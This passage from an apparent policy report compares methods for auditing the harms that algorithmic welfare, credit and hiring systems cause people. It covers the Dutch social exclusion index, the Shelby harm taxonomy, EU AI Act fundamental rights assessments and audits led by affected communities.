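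Identifying the people affected required a separate, temporary act, which from July 2023 allowed the justice ministry to link lists from the tax authority, the courts and the child protection board. The ministry found 3,103 children and 1,878 parents affected by both the scandal and a removal. Parents had at least six weeks to have their data deleted before the ministry shared the lists for research. This option protects their privacy, but it will bias a study if the parents who use it differ from those who do not.

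The act covered only victims of the scandal. Nobody had an equivalent list of removals among other families, so researchers still could not build a comparison group. This was the other reason Statistics Netherlands refused the commission's request. A law that permits linkage for an audit should therefore also cover people the system did not affect, even though this means processing sensitive data about many more citizens.

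The data an auditor needs may also no longer exist. The Dutch agencies told the ministry's researchers that they do not keep or share the results of risk selection. This prevents an old flag from affecting someone later, but it also prevents auditors from finding out whom the system flagged. A statistics office could keep a coded copy for a fixed period, with no access for the officials who decide on benefits.

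The SCP's research shows how records and questionnaires can complement each other. For their study of childhood poverty, Vrooman and colleagues used income records going back to 1985 to find people who had or had not been poor as children, then interviewed 996 of them as adults. The interviews covered exclusion, which the records did not, but respondents had to remember their childhoods. In an audit, surveying people before the system starts would avoid relying on memory.

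### The audit in order

An auditor with access to the organisation and a statistics office could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the affected people from the system's own log. Include everyone it flagged, refused or could not score, and those who have since left the programme. Do not start from complaints, which over-represent people who were harmed.
2. State what the system is being compared with, and why the organisation could realistically have done that instead.
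3. Decide which of the four dimensions the system could affect, how soon, and through which decision. Write down the questions, cut-offs and calculations before collecting any results.
4. Calculate the sample size for the smallest harm that would matter. If there are too few people, say so at the outset and plan more interviews and file reviews.
5. Form the comparison group. Draw lots if the organisation is introducing the system in stages. Otherwise use people just below a threshold or closely matched people, and remove anyone the system has also harmed.
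6. Survey both groups before the system starts. If it is already running, reconstruct their earlier position from income, debt and benefit records.
7. Check that the groups were moving in parallel, using at least two earlier measurements where they exist.
8. Survey both groups again after six months and after at least a year. Make an extra effort to reach people who do not reply.
9. Read a random sample of files and interview the people concerned, to establish what the model, the official and the law each contributed.
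10. Report the change on each dimension with its margin of error, the number of people this represents and the largest harm that the data cannot rule out. Describe an inconclusive result as inconclusive in the heading as well as in the text.

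## How the model compares with other ways of auditing harm

An audit that follows these steps could take well over a year and thousands of interviews. It is worth the cost only if it finds harm that cheaper methods miss. The case for it can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Fairness metrics compare a system's outputs or errors between groups.
2. Some serious harms lie in what happens to people after the output.
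3. The four dimensions describe those harms.
4. An auditor can measure the harms and attribute them to the system.
5. Therefore, an audit based on the model finds something that fairness metrics miss.

### Does the argument hold?

Auditors usually use fairness metrics to compare a system's outputs, but they can also use them to compare things like the share of each group in arrears. The four-dimension model therefore has no mathematical advantage over fairness metrics, but it gives auditors a reason to collect the data for these other comparisons.

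Some harms also begin before the output, in the choice of what to predict. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a 2019 study of software that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted costs as a stand-in for medical need. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

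An exclusion survey would probably have missed this problem. The 17-item index asks whether people went without medical or dental treatment, but a patient who has never heard of an extra-care programme has no reason to mention it. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with how ill people were, which is much cheaper than running a survey.

The claim that serious harm can follow an apparently fair output is easier to defend. *AI in Everyday Life* (2026) argues that even technically fair systems can damage people's relations with institutions, but it illustrates this with composite stories, which don't show how often it happens. Robodebt is better evidence, because it applied one formula to everybody and still left people without necessities.

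The four dimensions describe only some of these harms. Robodebt also caused mental illness, which the Dutch model would treat as a risk factor rather than as exclusion. The survey questions capture even fewer harms, since a family could lose its ration card without any change in its score for social rights.

The weakest part of the argument is attributing harm to the AI system. Statistics Netherlands had thousands of affected families to study and still could not tell whether the childcare benefits scandal had led to more or fewer child protection measures. For a system that affects a few hundred people, a survey would usually detect only very large effects.

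The conclusion therefore holds for large systems whose owners cooperate, provided the auditor adds questions. But improving on a metric based on outputs is easy, because any sensible list of outcomes covers things that such a metric leaves out. An auditor who asked about debts, evictions and skipped meals would find many of the same harms without using the concept of social exclusion. The Dutch model improves on such a list by providing tested questions, national figures for comparison and a way to see whether several problems affect the same people. To justify its cost, it also has to compare well with fuller methods.

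### A taxonomy of harms

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and sorted the harms they found into five classes:

- Representational harms occur when a system reinforces unjust beliefs about social groups. In one example, an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" disproportionately returned pictures of Black women.
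- Allocative harms occur when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from groups that are already at a disadvantage, for instance by not showing them adverts for housing.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups. People may have to change how they speak, or lose the benefit of the product.
- Interpersonal harms affect relations between people, or between people and institutions. They include loss of control, stalking and other violence that technology makes easier, damage to health, and violations of privacy.
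- Societal harms affect whole societies, for example through disinformation, worse working conditions or pollution.

The five classes contain 20 sub-types. They mostly describe what a system does, whereas the Dutch dimensions describe what a person lacks.

| Harm | Shelby and colleagues | Four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a benefit or a home | Allocative: loss of opportunity | Social rights |
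| Debt, arrears, going without necessities | Allocative: economic loss | Material deprivation |
| Software that misunderstands some speakers | Quality of service | Only if they lose contact or access |
| Fewer friends, loneliness | No sub-type of its own | Social participation |
| Departure from dominant norms | Not covered | Normative integration |
| Illness or distress | Interpersonal | Risk factor only |
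| Stalking and harassment | Interpersonal | Only through its consequences |
| Surveillance | Interpersonal: violation of privacy | Not covered |
| Stereotyping and demeaning of groups | Representational | Not covered |
| Disinformation, environmental damage | Societal | Not covered |
| Several problems in one person | Acknowledged but not counted | Counted |

The taxonomy is better than the Dutch model for working out what could go wrong. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney found that online searches for names common among Black Americans brought up more adverts with the word "arrest" than searches for names common among white Americans. Shelby and colleagues classify this as demeaning a social group. An auditor using the Dutch model would have nothing to report until such an advert caused somebody to lose a home or a friend.

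But the taxonomy has no questions, thresholds or units. A system that causes two sub-types of harm, such as destitution and violence, may be worse than one that causes six minor ones. Adding up harms would also count some events twice, a problem that a survey avoids by counting people. When software garbles a woman's video application and the employer rejects her, she suffers both a quality-of-service harm and an allocative one. About 80% of the reviewed articles described more than one type of harm.

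Shelby and her co-authors acknowledge that their sources mostly reflect Eurocentric views and that a fixed list can stop people from imagining other harms. They finished collecting material in July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. An auditor could use the taxonomy to decide which harms to look for, then use the Dutch questions to count those that affect people's living conditions.

### Assessing fundamental rights

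Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt, although hiring software can count as high-risk.

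According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the organisation has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- how staff will oversee the system; and
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

It then sends the results to the national authority that supervises the Act, and it must update any information it later considers out of date.

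These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) dates the amendments' entry into force to 27 July 2026. Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an unchanged credit model without ever assessing it, and a welfare office could use an older fraud model without complying until 2030.

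The four dimensions would fit easily into such an assessment. Under risks of harm, a welfare office could write that claimants without savings may fall into arrears if it stops their payments. Under measures, it could promise to keep paying them during investigations. If the office expected 1% of honest claimants to fall into arrears and a later survey found that 7% had, it would have good reason to revise the assessment.

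A rights assessment covers more issues than the Dutch model, including privacy and discrimination, and it takes place early enough to prevent harm. But the organisation assesses itself, and it predicts outcomes without measuring them. Before the childcare benefits scandal broke, the Dutch tax authority believed the law required parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small fault, so it could have assessed its risk model without mentioning these repayments.

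There is also disagreement about how wide the assessment should be. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) argue in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* that AI can affect more rights than the 23 the Act identifies. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) wants regulators to interpret "AI" broadly because simpler systems can also discriminate. It has also asked for clear guidance on the assessments. A 2025 Commission proposal, published by the Council of the EU, listed guidelines with a template as still in preparation. Public bodies can also use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, in which ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights divide the work into five phases.

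#### The Dutch assessment

Dutch public bodies have had their own assessment since 2021, when Utrecht University developed it for the interior ministry. The English version, *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (Government of the Netherlands, 2022), has four parts. The first covers why the organisation wants an algorithm, the second covers the data and how the algorithm works, and the third covers what staff will do with its output. The fourth covers which fundamental rights the algorithm could infringe and how the organisation would justify that.

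The government published a second version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), in February 2026. It takes less time to work through and follows the requirements of Article 27. Organisations do not have to redo assessments they made with the first version. According to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), the changes draw on experience within government.

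ICTRecht's *AI in the public sector* points out that the Dutch assessment also covers simple rule-based systems that do not qualify as AI. This is an important advantage because a European scheme as simple as Robodebt might escape Article 27, but an agency could still choose to use the Dutch assessment. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024), which reports on 15 projects at Dutch government organisations, notes that the assessment can also evaluate algorithms already in use. An agency could therefore add survey results to it.

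The assessment was still voluntary at the time of a ministry letter in the Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official publications. The ministry recommended it and was exploring whether to make a human rights assessment more binding for certain algorithms. Since July 2026, a technical agreement, NTA 8047, has also covered profiling algorithms. According to Digital Government, it gives organisations practical steps for managing bias and discrimination.

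European law now gives more support to comparing groups than to tracking what happens to people afterwards. The Digital Omnibus on AI extends a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, from organisations that develop AI systems to those that use them. They may use such data on this basis only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) adds that the law does not oblige anyone to look for bias. A welfare office could rely on this rule to compare error rates by ethnic group, but would need another legal basis to link claimants to their health records.

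### Audits led by affected people

An organisation that assesses its own system may overlook harms that are obvious to the people it has refused. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, the developer examines its own system. In a second-party audit, the developer hires a contractor, who may be reluctant to upset a client. A third-party auditor has no contract with the developer. Journalists, researchers, regulators, users and affected communities can all fill this role.

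Events in Telangana and Amsterdam show what affected people can contribute, although none was a full audit. Bismillah Bee traced the car that had led to the cancellation of her family's ration card, and S. Q. Masood's petition led to court-ordered checks on all the cancelled cards. In Amsterdam, benefit recipients questioned whether the city should score every applicant at all, a question the city could not settle with its bias tests.

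Affected people are particularly well placed to decide which harms an audit should cover. The SCP consulted citizens, but its focus groups discussed what exclusion meant to people in general. A claimants' group might worry most about months of waiting or the humiliation of a home visit, and the index has no question about either.

A claimants' group cannot estimate how common a harm is from its members' experiences, because people tend to join after something has gone wrong. It also struggles to get data. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the AI Act for giving researchers and civil society no right of access, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers some access to the largest online platforms. Under the Omnibus, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can get documents through the authority that supervises the AI Act, but a claimants' group would have to persuade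 one of those bodies to ask.

The group could choose the questions while an independent auditor chose the respondents at random. The group's records could also show whether the organisation's list, from which the auditor planned to sample, is complete. Suppose the group has documented 120 people who applied for help and never received a decision, but only 90 of them are on the list. The audit would then miss a quarter of these applicants, even if everyone sampled responded.

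### The power test and duties not to exclude

Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to examine who has power over a system as well as whether it treats groups alike. Their "power test" has four questions:

1. Who defined the problem?
2. Who controls the system?
3. Who receives the benefits and bears the errors?
4. Who can contest the decision?

The question about defining the problem would require an organisation to name the alternatives it considered, explain any proxy it used, such as cost as a measure of medical need, and say what would happen without automation. The question about control covers who owns the data and software, and whether the organisation could change suppliers. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest adding all four questions to existing assessments instead of creating a new regulator.

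In Telangana, asking the test's question about control before the launch could have revealed that the supplier's rights would keep the code of Samagra Vedika secret. The Dutch model would not record this, because it measures people's circumstances. The two approaches overlap on who bears the burden of errors. An office may save money by making claimants prove it wrong, as happened under Robodebt, when people had to look for old payslips. The test has no scale for measuring this burden, so an auditor could use the Dutch model's four dimensions to find out how it affected people.

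Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that choosing what a system predicts is already a policy decision, and that an audit should make clear who made it. This is a persuasive reply to the objection that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to elected politicians, as long as auditors report the choice without overruling it. But it also means that calling this a "test" overstates it, because no particular answer counts as a failure.

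*Beyond Bias* (Waghmare, 2026) proposes legal duties instead. A "Minimum Access Guarantee" would bar AI from putting unreasonable obstacles between people and a basic level of service. "Non-Exclusion Duties" would require organisations to avoid foreseeable exclusion, whether or not they intended to discriminate. The paper divides access into three kinds: material (devices, a connection and time), capability (language, literacy and provision for disabled people) and institutional (rules, paperwork, help and appeals). One of its principles is that people should have a basic route to the service that does not depend on AI.

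These duties would avoid much of the difficulty of proving cause and effect. In Jharkhand, researchers needed a very large experiment to establish that fingerprint checks had cut some people's rations. An inspector could have visited a few ration shops in a day and asked what happened to customers who could not use the scanner. The inspector would not have learned how much food people had lost, but the state could have corrected the problem before they lost more.

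An alternative route has to work in practice. Telangana's fallback for failed fingerprint checks gave local officials an opportunity for fraud. Access duties are also of limited use when the harm comes from a demand for money. Someone with a false Robodebt needed the government to drop the claim, and easier contact with the office would have helped only if staff were willing to drop it.

### Other models of exclusion

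An auditor who wants to measure exclusion does not have to use the Dutch version. In 2007, Ruth Levitas and colleagues designed the Bristol Social Exclusion Matrix for the British government. Joanna Mack's *Social exclusion* (2016) sets out its three domains and ten sub-domains:

| Domain | Sub-domains |
|---|---|
| Resources | Money and possessions; use of public and private services; support from other people |
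| Participation | Work and other economic activity; social life; education, skills and culture; politics and civic life |
| Quality of life | Health; home and neighbourhood; crime, harm and criminalisation |

The matrix includes work and health, which the Dutch model treats as risk factors, and has no dimension for compliance with norms. It lists "criminalisation" under quality of life, so someone auditing a fraud detection system can record a false accusation as harm to the claimant. The Dutch model instead directs attention to the claimant's conduct, which is the problem Levitas had warned about.

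The matrix is harder to turn into a result. Mack writes that nobody knows how the domains interact, and that it is risky to treat some as more important than others. More outcomes also mean more false alarms. If an auditor tests unrelated outcomes separately, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is

- 1 − 0.95⁴ = 19% with four outcomes, and
- 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40% with ten.

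An auditor could avoid this by choosing two or three sub-domains in advance, or by requiring stronger evidence for each.

The model by Burchardt and colleagues suits hiring software better than the Dutch one. It has a production dimension, so a person who stays out of work after a wrongful rejection counts as excluded straight away. It also accounts for time by multiplying the number of dimensions on which a person is excluded by how long the exclusion lasts. Someone excluded on two dimensions for one year scores 2, as does someone excluded on one dimension for two years. The Dutch researchers agree that duration matters, but their index records only a person's situation at the time of the survey.

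Burchardt and colleagues have no separate dimension for access to services. In their model, a woman who loses her legal aid or her place on a housing list would not count as excluded if her spending, work, political activity and friendships stayed the same. The Dutch social rights dimension is therefore a better starting point for welfare and identity systems, even though its survey items are poor. Burchardt's version fits hiring software better. For most public services, the most practical choice is to keep the Dutch questions, which have national results for comparison, and record employment, health and false accusations as separate outcomes.

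### Harm on bad terms

All these models look mainly for things people lack or cannot take part in. Amartya Sen argued in 2000 that this misses part of the problem. He distinguished exclusion from unfavourable inclusion, in which people take part but on very bad terms. For example, a labourer tied to an employer by debt has a job but is harmed by its terms.

Predatory lending works in a similar way. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants in each of two groups for a one-month loan of €500, but charges a fee of €15 in group A and €75 in group B. After six months, a borrower who can afford only the fee and renews the loan each month will have paid €90 in group A or €450 in group B, and will still owe the original €500.

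The approval rates are equal, so a fairness metric based on them would not detect a problem. Counting the people whom the system cannot score, as Tucker recommends, would not detect one either, because the lender has scored everyone. If more people in group B can now borrow, an auditor who asks about access to banking might even conclude that their social rights have improved.

The material deprivation scale should register the damage once borrowers have trouble getting by. By then they may have been paying the fees for months, and it may never register the losses of borrowers who pay from savings. Comparing what the two groups pay would reveal the problem immediately. Shelby and colleagues list unequal pricing as a form of economic loss, so an auditor who started from their taxonomy would be more likely to check the contracts.

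Surveillance is harder to detect with the Dutch model. Denmark's benefits agency combines records on millions of residents, most of whom it never investigates. These people can have enough money, good health care and plenty of friends, and their answers to the index would not change just because the agency's model had examined their household. If some of them stop claiming a benefit to avoid the checks, the lost benefit would count as a shortfall in social rights, but the intrusion would not. A rights assessment is the better method for surveillance because it can treat the loss of privacy as a harm in itself.

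Efforts to include more people can subject them to more surveillance. For example, a lender can score someone with a thin credit file by collecting their phone or shopping records. An auditor who counted only the people left out would record this as progress and miss the added surveillance.

Auditors can partly close this gap by asking people what the service cost them, what information they had to give, and whether they could have refused these terms and still received the service. In Telangana, families now have to verify their identity biometrically to keep their ration cards. If a family does so because it needs the rice, any exclusion survey would record it as having full access to food, and only the question about refusal would show that it had no choice.
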